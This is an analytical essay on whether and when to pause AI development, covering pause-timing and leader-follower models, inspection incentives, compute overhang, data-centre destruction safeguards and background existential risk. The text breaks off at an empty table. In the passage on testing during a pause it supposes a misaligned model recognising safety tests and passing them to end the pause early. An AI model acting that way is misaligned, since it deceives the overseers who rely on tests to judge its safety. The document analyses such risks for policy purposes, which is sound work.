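Gan tests the same idea by assuming that a month of safety research is three times as productive at the end of takeoff as at the beginning. In a separate test, he assumes that half of all safety knowledge loses its value as capability rises from its lowest level to its highest. In each case, the company pauses for 12 months, moves the idle research computing to safety, and then resumes its old path. Without the pause, the risk is 75%.

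| Research at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that keeps its value | Best time to pause | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Risk if it comes at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more productive | All | At the start | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as productive | All | At the start | 15% | 15% |
| No more productive | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as productive | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

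Waiting helps noticeably only when both things are true, and even then it lowers the risk by only three points more than pausing at once. Pausing lowers the risk by at least 44 points in every row, so on these assumptions, whether a pause happens matters much more than when. But a tripling is modest compared with what Kokotajlo hopes for from vast numbers of trustworthy AIs. If strong AIs made safety research 50 times as productive, a later pause would lower the risk by far more.

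The case for a late pause also depends on whether people can safely keep a very strong model. In Bostrom's main calculations, the AI can cause a catastrophe only once somebody launches it, although he considers that other dangers, such as new bioweapons, might raise death rates around the same time. In Gan's model, the strong AI is a danger for as long as it exists, which is why the last row of the earlier table is negative. The incidents of 2026 somewhat support Gan's assumption, since some involved unreleased models. But none came close to causing a catastrophe, and better containment would make Bostrom's assumption more realistic.

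A late pause is also easy to mistime. If regulators meant to pause at month 15 but misjudged the AIs' progress by two months, the pause would be harmful instead of useful. METR finds that research abilities are getting harder to measure, which makes such a mistake more likely. If the government has also promised to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling, the pause has to begin before the risk crosses it. In the version where late research is more productive and knowledge fades, Gan finds that a ceiling of 0.15 a month leaves only about ten weeks in which a 12-month pause can begin. Under his original, stricter ceiling, a 12-month pause can't begin at any point without breaking the promise.

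Bostrom warns that if an early pause seems to achieve nothing, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would really help. Lifland nevertheless wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a joint slowdown. If that led to an agreement lasting ten years, it would hardly matter that safety research achieved little in the first few months.

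The length of a pause can depend on what researchers learn during it, because research can show how dangerous a system is as well as make it safer. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Researchers test it each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. The best policy is to end the pause soon if the system keeps passing and to extend it if the system keeps failing. OpenAI set a similar condition for its September pause, saying it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

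Such tests can identify terrible systems but are poor at telling fairly safe ones apart. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%. If it passes twice in a row, ignoring any improvement between tests, the chance that the lower figure is correct rises from 50% to 95%. If the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, two passes raise that chance only to 56%. A misaligned model that recognised the tests could also pass them all, which would end the pause too early.

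## What happens when rivals do not stop

If the US paused and China didn't, China would eventually catch up and then take the lead. The world would still get dangerous AI, perhaps a year or two later and from a different country. Marks's fear of "less responsible" competitors is a version of this objection to a unilateral pause. The strength of the objection depends on how long China would need to catch up and whether it might agree to stop as well.

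### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese companies get much of their progress by copying American ones, and they would have less and less to copy after a halt. They train models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use methods that American researchers discovered.

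Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most effective way to slow China's progress is to slow US progress, because China copies American companies. Some of the copying requires no secrets, since anyone could see that Anthropic's bet on coding agents was paying off. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies, though there is little public information about this. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. His rough guess is that this would slow progress by 25–50% and let China catch up only a little.

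Racing may not protect the US lead. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from being able to keep a determined government out of their systems, so China might get superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. If the US slowed down and used the time to improve its security, it could have a larger lead when it mattered most.

### Gan's leader and follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower. The follower's speed is

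$$a + \delta G,$$

where $a$ is the progress it makes through its own research, $G$ is the gap in capability, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$, and $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right).$$

If a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up after the leader halts, copying must have supplied about 80% of the follower's progress before the halt. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months. Closing the remaining 31% takes another six months because the follower has to rely more on its own research. For the same 12-month catch-up time, copying's share would have to be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly.

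The full model adds growing computing power, research that speeds up as AIs improve, and the hazards and safety knowledge from Gan's first model. It keeps the hypothetical 75% risk from a full-speed takeoff by the leader. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind, creates dangers of its own, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In his main results, the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country uses its AI to stop the other's programme.

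| Course of action | Global risk, 18-month takeoff | Global risk, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The risk is of a catastrophic failure or loss of control anywhere in the world, not specifically of extinction. The estimates for mutual pauses assume that both countries keep the agreement and continue their safety research.

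The leader can pause alone for only about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This limit explains most of the difference between 29% and 6.7%. If both countries paused for just 12 months, the risk would be 27%, barely lower than when the leader pauses alone. So in this model, the rival's cooperation helps mainly by letting the leader pause for longer.

The low figures also depend heavily on the assumption that the winner ends the danger from the loser. If the follower continues until it completes its own takeoff, the risk is 79% with a 24-month mutual pause, 94% with a 12-month pause by the leader, and 99% with a race. If the leader shared its safety research and the follower adopted half of that progress, the risk after the leader's pause would fall from 94% to 47%. Competing countries might be willing to share this research even if they shared nothing else.

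A slower takeoff makes every course in the table riskier. The follower copies at about the same monthly rate at either speed, so it probably stays closer behind a slower leader and reaches more dangerous levels before the leader finishes. The follower causes 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk that remain after a 36-month mutual pause. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, the total would fall to 1.5%. Gan treats a 36-month takeoff as slow because the AI Futures Project's published medians range from 9 to 18 months.

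### Slowing down while a rival races

A leader that only slows down can keep its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, the follower's research alone would run at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same date and level of capability. The leader could therefore cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to about 0.85% and still finish first. But at that minimum, takeoff lasts nearly four years and the global risk is 72%, mostly from the follower.

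Some rules that reduce the risk from the leader's own AI increase the global risk. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in takeoff, when models are most dangerous, so the follower can catch up with a similar model and much less safety knowledge. A rule that companies must do AI research with older models, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, raises the global risk to 87% for the same reason. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works much better. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capability and 25% for safety throughout, the global risk is 41%.

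This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's view that most of the extra time should come late in takeoff. That view may still be right for a joint slowdown, or for a country with a very long lead, but a government acting alone has to consider what its rival will be able to build during those late months.

Better security also gives the leader more time. If the US halved the rate at which the follower copies, it could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk after its longest pause would fall from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might do, would lower the risk only to 24%. But the two changes differ in size, and Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost, so these figures don't show which policy would reduce risk more for its cost.

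### Overhang

Chips and methods that accumulate during a pause, called an overhang, can make progress faster once the pause ends. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of $2^4 = 16$ during a two-year pause. In Gan's model, the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, so research restarts four times as fast. A takeoff then takes about six and a half months instead of 18.

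Gan finds that the longer a mutual pause lasts, the faster a follower who cheats could catch up with a leader that is still pausing. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the gap between their best models hasn't changed. This needn't be dangerous if countries use the pause to learn about safety and restart together. It is much more worrying if one of them restarts in secret, because inspectors have less time to notice. If they take ten months to detect a violation, they would catch it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

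Gan asks whether the two countries would keep to the agreement voluntarily. In his example, which uses invented values, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of detection in time is at least

$$\frac{3.2 - 2.5}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 32\%.$$

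As the time to respond shrinks, maintaining that 32% requires more inspections, and their total cost rises. After 18.9 months, this cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement, so the 24-month pause that leaves a 6.7% risk would fail before it ended. If the agreement also required matched safety research, it could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspections would make even the full 36-month pause possible, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

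Deterring a rational government is also a fairly low standard, because a country that cheated despite a 32% chance of detection would still succeed 68% of the time. But success in this example only means overtaking the frozen leader. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower moves ahead, but the leader then restarts and still completes its takeoff first. Cheating gains the follower something important only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

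Agreements between equals are harder to start. At the start of the pause, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to copy it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. The agreement could then never begin at Gan's original inspection cost, but it could at half that cost.

The threat to restart may also not be credible. In the example, the governments believe that a race between them carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses his model's own figure of 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so inspections don't deter it. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made the race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the inspections cost too much. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the threat works from the start, but after the first few days neither country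 gains enough from the agreement to justify paying for inspections.

### Making data centres destroyable

Plan A would create a much larger overhang than Gan's pauses would. From about 2030, it holds back better methods and makes AI more capable mainly by adding chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, a takeoff that would otherwise have taken a year might therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use every published method that regulators had forbidden.

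One reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. That is a good reason to doubt the one-day takeoff, but a takeoff of two months instead of a year would still be bad enough.

How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been without the deal. Forethought points out that someone who already expects a 99% chance of extinction has little to lose from a faster takeoff. Someone who puts the risk at 10% because they expect a chip shortage to keep takeoff slow has much more to lose, since the deal would remove the shortage.

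*AI 2040* proposes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal broke down, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, which would return both to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. New American chips would work only while China kept sending them codes, and new Chinese chips would depend on codes from the US. The US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *AI 2040* would build the means of sabotage into the data centres in advance.

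The safeguard has to work fast. If takeoff lasts two weeks, taking a few days to confirm the violation could be too slow, and the cheating country could copy its models to another site before the data centres were destroyed. Troops might also arrive to defend the data centres, so Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres abroad.

His main worry is that nobody would enforce the deal. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack might also stop it from enforcing the deal. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return and would still face an American head start. To stop the US from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

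China would also end up weaker relative to the US. By 2040 in the scenario, the US has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. The US also has 80% of the older chips kept in storage, safe from destruction, while China has 8%. If everything else were destroyed, the US would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cost is deliberate, because countries shouldn't destroy each other's data centres over a tariff. He expects them to handle lesser violations through ordinary diplomacy and to destroy data centres only to prevent something even worse. Research logs would be public and updated in real time, so rivals and outside scientists could spot a violation quickly. But he shared the interviewer's worry that both countries might refuse to wreck their economies and instead race with the extra chips. Davidson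 suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but giving AIs that power seems an odd way to guard against losing control of them.

### Limiting chips instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let AI improve slowly through better software. No stockpile of chips would build up, so a broken deal would be less dangerous and countries would have less reason to break it. Gan's results also suggest that limiting chips would help. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, his agreement would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If computing power did not grow and methods did not improve, the time a cheat needed to catch up would not shrink during the pause.

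However, better software may be a more dangerous way to make AI capable than more chips. A company with few chips has a stronger incentive to use efficient models that reason in internal numbers, known as "neuralese", rather than a very large model that reasons in words people can read. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align such models eventually, but under Plan A they could do so later, with more capable AIs to help.

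Software is also much easier to steal than a data centre. A hidden project could steal a better method and run it on whatever chips it had. Davidson's partial remedies are better security, methods that work well only at very large scale, and software designed for the chips in legal data centres so that it runs badly on others. Plan A is less vulnerable to theft because it relies on chips for progress, but that reliance also creates its large overhang.

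Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with limits on chips because they are easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more chips, although building them would take a while. Governments that had already allowed a huge build-up of chips would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy them. This seems right, as long as the software developed in the meantime isn't already dangerous, since governments can't take back a published method.

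Plan A would also bring China much closer to the US in chips and methods. Davidson thinks this would make Chinese dominance more likely if the deal collapsed, but still expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Cheating in declared and hidden data centres

A government could cheat by misusing a declared data centre or by running a secret one. For declared sites, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record network traffic. The owner would commit to records of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check a random sample on isolated computers. They could then tell whether the chips were training a new model or just running an approved one.

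Inspectors can detect false records by checking a small random sample. If 1% of the records were false and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. This assumes that the monitoring devices record everything, which a government with skilled hackers would try to prevent. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

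Hidden sites are harder to rule out. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are difficult to conceal. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5% of chips, based partly on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Smuggling complicates this, because China can't declare chips that its government has lost track of. The US might then suspect a secret project even if there wasn't one.

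The AI Futures Project worked through a scenario in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The team thinks such a project would need more than a decade, and a rough calculation shows why. If the project has 1% as much computing power as a leading open project, and every tenfold cut in computing power makes takeoff five times slower, then its takeoff would be 25 times slower. A takeoff that would last one year in the open would therefore last 25 years in secret.

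Kokotajlo uses the same relationship to answer people who expect hidden projects to succeed quickly. In the example, a hidden project could finish within two years only if an open one could finish in about a month. Anyone who thinks a hidden project could finish that quickly should be even more alarmed about open projects in today's large data centres. This is a good answer to the claim that covert projects make a deal pointless, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold, because a fast takeoff would make racing more dangerous and the deal harder to enforce.

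Critics mostly expect a breakthrough that makes the number of chips matter much less. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion thought researchers would probably discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the US has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. Kokotajlo was open to this but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would learn of any such method, and either could use it without the other knowing.

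In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a critic asks whether a covert project could rush to develop a more brain-like AI. The reply is that there have rarely been sudden leaps that work with far less computing power than the leading projects have. One could still happen during a long agreement, and under Plan A billions of expert-level AIs would be doing research throughout. They might find an efficient method sooner than the historical record suggests, although regulators would try to steer them away from it.

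*Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Better methods could greatly shorten the time a covert project would need. If a leaked method made the project in the example five times as fast, its takeoff would shrink from 25 years to five, about the length of the pause Plan A schedules from 2035 to 2040.

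## Dangers that a stop leaves in place or creates

Even if every country obeyed a stop, the world would still have nuclear weapons and laboratories that can make diseases deadlier. If safe advanced AI would have reduced those dangers, a stop would prolong them. Enforcing a stop would also require powers that a government could abuse, perhaps permanently.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and Ord's estimates

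In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. His estimate for unaligned AI alone was one in ten, higher than for all other risks combined. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists his other large estimates, including one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers.

If the dangers are independent, taking AI out of Ord's total leaves a background risk of about 7% over the century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08% a year, or 0.8% over a ten-year stop. An even spread probably overstates the danger of the next few decades, because much of the risk comes from technologies that don't exist yet. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* also quotes Ord's warning that his estimates are only meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Natural disasters hardly matter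 over such short periods. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year.

Four years after the book came out, Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range scientists had considered and extreme warming looked less likely. He also thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, a new arms race seemed likely, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

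Researchers produced several Covid vaccines within a year, while the fastest previous vaccine had taken ten. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists kept making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Ord also expected language models to help more people engineer diseases, unless developers removed the models' ability to do so. A stop would prevent stronger models from adding to this danger, but people could still misuse the existing ones.

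An aligned superintelligence might help with all of this, for example by designing vaccines quickly or finding a way for the nuclear powers to disarm together. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers building it early to protect people from later technologies, but argues that hurrying would leave less time to solve alignment and might increase the total risk. Some protection doesn't need superintelligence. Ord is excited about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal an unknown pathogen, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. Governments could pay for both during a stop.

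Few of the other dangers seem likely to kill everyone soon. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* calls the risk of literal extinction from anything except AGI "vanishingly small for the foreseeable future". The commenter thinks the closest candidate is a kind of advanced biotechnology that is probably many decades away without AI, and that the world could therefore safely pause AI for at least that long. Ord likewise knew of no scientific pathway from a nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow.

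This is only one commenter's guess about biotechnology, but it is compatible with Ord's estimates, which cover a whole century and include disasters that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. Someone who worries only about extinction in the next 20 years should use a background risk well below 0.08% a year.

### Binder's model of when to deploy

In 2021 Damon Binder proposed a simple model of how long to wait. Each year carries a background risk $b$ of extinction. At any time, humanity can deploy a superintelligence. If it is aligned, all the background risk ends and humanity flourishes. If it isn't, everyone dies. Let $r(t)$ be the chance that a system deployed after $t$ years is misaligned. The chance of a good outcome is then

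$$e^{-bt}\,[1 - r(t)].$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance that the deployment goes well. Suppose that research lowers $r$ at a constant rate $s$. Waiting another year helps until the AI risk has fallen to

$$r^* = \frac{b}{b+s}.$$

Binder's example assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year. On these assumptions, people should wait until the AI risk is about 1% before deploying. If the AI risk starts at 50%, an invented figure, the wait is about 39 years. The chance of extinction during the wait is 3.8%, and the remaining AI risk brings the total to 4.8%, compared with 50% for deploying at once.

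With a background risk of 1% a year, people should deploy after 17 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 9%. The total risk is then 23%, still much lower than if they deployed immediately. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. The model also implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually deploy however dangerous the AI is, since otherwise something else is certain to kill them.

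For an actual stop, the risk of it collapsing politically would probably matter more than the background risk. If a stop has a 3% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 31% chance of lasting the 39 years in the example. Binder assumes that humanity can wait as long as it likes.

Binder does consider governments that care mostly about their own survival. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would deploy AI once the risk from it fell to 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1%. He therefore warns that spreading a safety technique could increase existential risk, by making AI just safe enough for such a government to deploy. This seems to be true only if something else, such as a treaty, would otherwise have stopped the government from deploying. If it would have deployed at 9% anyway, the technique only makes it deploy sooner.

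### When faster progress is safer

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor, consider technology in general. They begin with a world in which the danger at any moment depends only on the current level of technology, $A$. Let $\delta(A)$ be the hazard rate at each level and $\dot{A}$ the speed of progress. The total hazard over all future time is

$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\, dA,$$

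and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is $e^{-X}$. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so it lowers $X$. If technology stopped for good, the hazard would stay above zero forever and a catastrophe would be certain.

This result has strict conditions:

- The hazard is always above zero, depends only on the level of technology, and has no separate component from the speed of progress.
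- Technology keeps advancing without limit.
- The total hazard is finite, which means that the world must eventually become safer and safer. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary speed-up makes no difference, although a permanent one might make the total finite.
- Every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally, including the protective ones.

The last condition is a serious obstacle to applying the result to AI. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protective policies and tools improve as time passes, regardless of how fast the dangerous technology advances, so speeding up that technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. The same would apply to a race in which AI systems improve much faster than people learn to align them.

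Developing a new technology can also be dangerous in itself (the step risk of the earlier sections). Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this hazard as proportional to $\dot{A}^{\zeta}$, where the exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) measures how sharply the hazard rises with the speed of progress. The table below shows the effect of doubling the speed of progress through some range of technology while safety policy stays the same.

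| $\zeta$ | Hazard per month | Time taken | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half | Half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Half | 0.7 times |
| 1 | Twice | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times | Half | Twice |

Without a change in policy, going faster lowers the total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1 and raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1. Arguing that racing leaves too little time for testing amounts to claiming that $\zeta$ is above 1 for AI. When all the danger comes from new developments, a complete halt is safest, because the world never reaches the later, riskier technologies.

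Policy can change the threshold. Richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to rise at first and then fall as countries grow richer. If a government is already making the best possible trade-off between safety and consumption, a brief speed-up lowers the total hazard when

$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma - 1}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the hazard responds to safety policy, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The formula holds only if $\gamma > 1$, technology grows at a constant percentage rate, and policy is powerful enough to outweigh the growing danger. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, the threshold rises from 1 to 3. The threshold remains 1 until it is worth giving up any consumption for safety.

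The higher threshold depends on a generous assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment can't, because every laboratory needs it. The threshold also depends on governments choosing good policies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result, and that they aren't arguing against regulating dangerous technologies.

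In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a condition quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), going faster makes the transitions themselves more dangerous only if the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that each increase in speed adds more danger than the one before. In that case, accelerating beyond a certain speed can raise the total risk, but the safest speed is still above zero if existing technology poses any danger.

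A stop on AI wouldn't halt all technological progress, because people would continue to develop vaccines, clean energy and other technologies. The loss would be real if AI was about to do most of that research. But the benefit of general progress is small in the paper's own illustration. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, rising as technology grows by 2% a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from 65% to about 65.7%. A ten-year delay to all technology would lower that chance by a similar amount, and a stop on AI alone would presumably lower it by less. Someone who expects a stop to reduce AI risk by 20 percentage points could easily accept this loss.

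In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology even when speeding it up is better for long-term survival.

### The powers needed to enforce a stop

Most people would hardly notice the first few years of inspections under the MIRI draft treaty. But as it took less computing to build a dangerous model, the inspectors would have to watch more and more people.

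Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) made this argument in 2023. He thought people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about $10^{24}$ FLOP, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. That much computing, which is the upper limit in the MIRI draft, cost only about $1 million at the time. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive might gain only about a decade.

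Governments would also have to suppress new methods, many of which come from small experiments and published papers. Barnett doubted that countries would cooperate for long, because they can't agree to abolish tax havens and the rewards from AI would be far larger. He concluded that holding AI back for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Bostrom imagined such a state, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck and officers check suspicious recordings.

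A government with these powers might keep them after the danger had passed, and a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Barnett points out that decades of communist rule still affect how East Germans vote. If a world government lasted for centuries, people might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and never build advanced AI at all.

These dangers depend heavily on how long the stop lasts. A ten-year agreement on large data centres wouldn't require people to wear cameras around their necks. Barnett argued against an indefinite pause and said he was quite uncertain about a short one.

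### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that society would use open-ended legal restrictions to delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Even a pause that governments meant to be short could lead to such a delay. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether. Overly strict rules can have a similar effect without a formal ban. The US still allows new nuclear power stations, but its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

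AI might be especially prone to this because a very capable model could hide its intentions. If companies had to prove a new model was safe before the pause could end, Barnett doubted they would manage it within decades. As chips accumulated, restarting would also become more frightening each year, so governments might keep extending the pause.

Some past moratoriums were temporary, and others led to lasting restrictions. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms. The 1958 moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above ground led to a lasting treaty, and bans on human cloning remain in place, though cloning is far less profitable than AI. A stop might also collapse too early, as the AI Futures Project fears its own deal could, but a higher chance of early collapse means a lower chance that the stop lasts too long.

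One reader replied to Barnett that countries would almost certainly rather end a pause than submit to total surveillance, so a pause would make global tyranny only slightly more likely. This is probably right if governments can still choose freely when maintaining the pause comes to require such surveillance, but it is less reassuring if they have already built up surveillance powers step by step.

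Supporters of a stop also argue that a race threatens freedom more than a stop would. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but a company or government with obedient superhuman AIs might not need them. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, but think the present course is more likely to. The coalition under their treaty would at least divide power between two rivals.

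Barnett agreed that there is a decent argument that AI makes totalitarianism easier, but thought it would be self-defeating to build a totalitarian state to prevent one. His objection is a good one against a century-long ban, but much weaker against ten years of inspections at data centres. He also accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the evidence for one was too abstract, partly because GPT-4 already seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that such understanding isn't enough, since models that can explain what is harmful have still done harm.

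### How large the background risk would have to be

Suppose that a stop lasts $T$ years and lowers the risk from AI from $r_0$ to $r_1$. Suppose also that safe AI, if people had built it at once, would have ended all the other dangers. The stop then improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe as long as the background risk per year is below

$$b = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}.$$

The table applies this to a ten-year stop. The first row uses Lifland's takeover estimates for the race and for Plan A, a slowdown. The second row uses the corresponding rough extinction figures. In the other rows, the risk after the stop is invented.

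| AI risk at full speed | AI risk after ten years | Background risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 28% | 11% a year |
| 19% | 7% | 1.4% a year |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% a year |
| 5% | 4% | 0.1% a year |
| 0.38% | 0% | 0.04% a year |

Ord's estimates imply a background risk, from causes other than AI, of about 0.08% a year. On Lifland's figures, that risk would have to be more than 100 times as high to cancel the benefit of a stop. If AI risk is 10% and a decade-long stop would halve it, the background risk would have to be about seven times as high. But if AI risk is 5%, the median answer among AI researchers, and the stop lowers it by only one percentage point, the benefit barely exceeds the background risk over the decade.

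The last row uses the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from AI. With that estimate and Ord's background rate, a ten-year stop would do more harm than good even if it removed all the risk from AI. But someone who puts the risk from AI that low may well also put the risk from pandemics lower than Ord does, in which case the comparison could go either way.

Safe AI might remove only part of the background risk. If it removed half, every figure in the last column would double. But if people learned nothing during the stop, $r_1$ would equal $r_0$, and any background risk would make the stop a mistake.

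The danger of tyranny could matter more than nuclear war or pandemics. For a reader who expects a ten-year stop to halve a 10% risk and accepts Ord's background rate, the stop is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than about 4.5 percentage points compared with racing. Inspections of large data centres might well add less than that, especially if a race could also produce a dictator, but a ban that required governments to watch every home computer would probably add more.

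## Whether pace matters more than safety effort and competence

Governments that slow AI development will probably also take more care in other ways, so a country might get much of the safety benefit by taking that care without slowing down.

### What changes along with the pace

The best-known estimates combine the effects of extra care and extra time. Greenblatt's plans range from a 75% risk under Plan E to 7% under Plan A, and no two differ only in time. Plans E and D differ mainly in effort. Companies race under both, but under Plan D a small team works on safety with limited computing power. Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan D at 45%, so he credits that team with removing 30 percentage points of risk while slowing development very little. The further 38-point drop from Plan D to Plan A comes from some mixture of time, money and cooperation.

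He now expects Plan A to lower the risk by less than this, and says much depends on how well governments carry it out. He thinks a near-ideal version would be about half as risky, although every version involves a long slowdown.

The scenario in *AI 2040* also combines delay with competence. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the scenario's America has extra foresight and "makes only good choices". Delay without competence went badly in two of Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises.

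### The same year, used differently

A model can hold time fixed, which forecasters rarely do. Suppose that a company stops advancing capability for 12 months at the start of takeoff and then follows its original path exactly a year late. Let $y$ be the speed of safety learning during the pause, as a multiple of the usual speed. With the rates that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's hypothetical example, and ignoring the danger while waiting, the risk is

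$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-1.386\,e^{-0.0861 \times 12\,y}\right).$$

| What the company does with the year | Learning speed $y$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|
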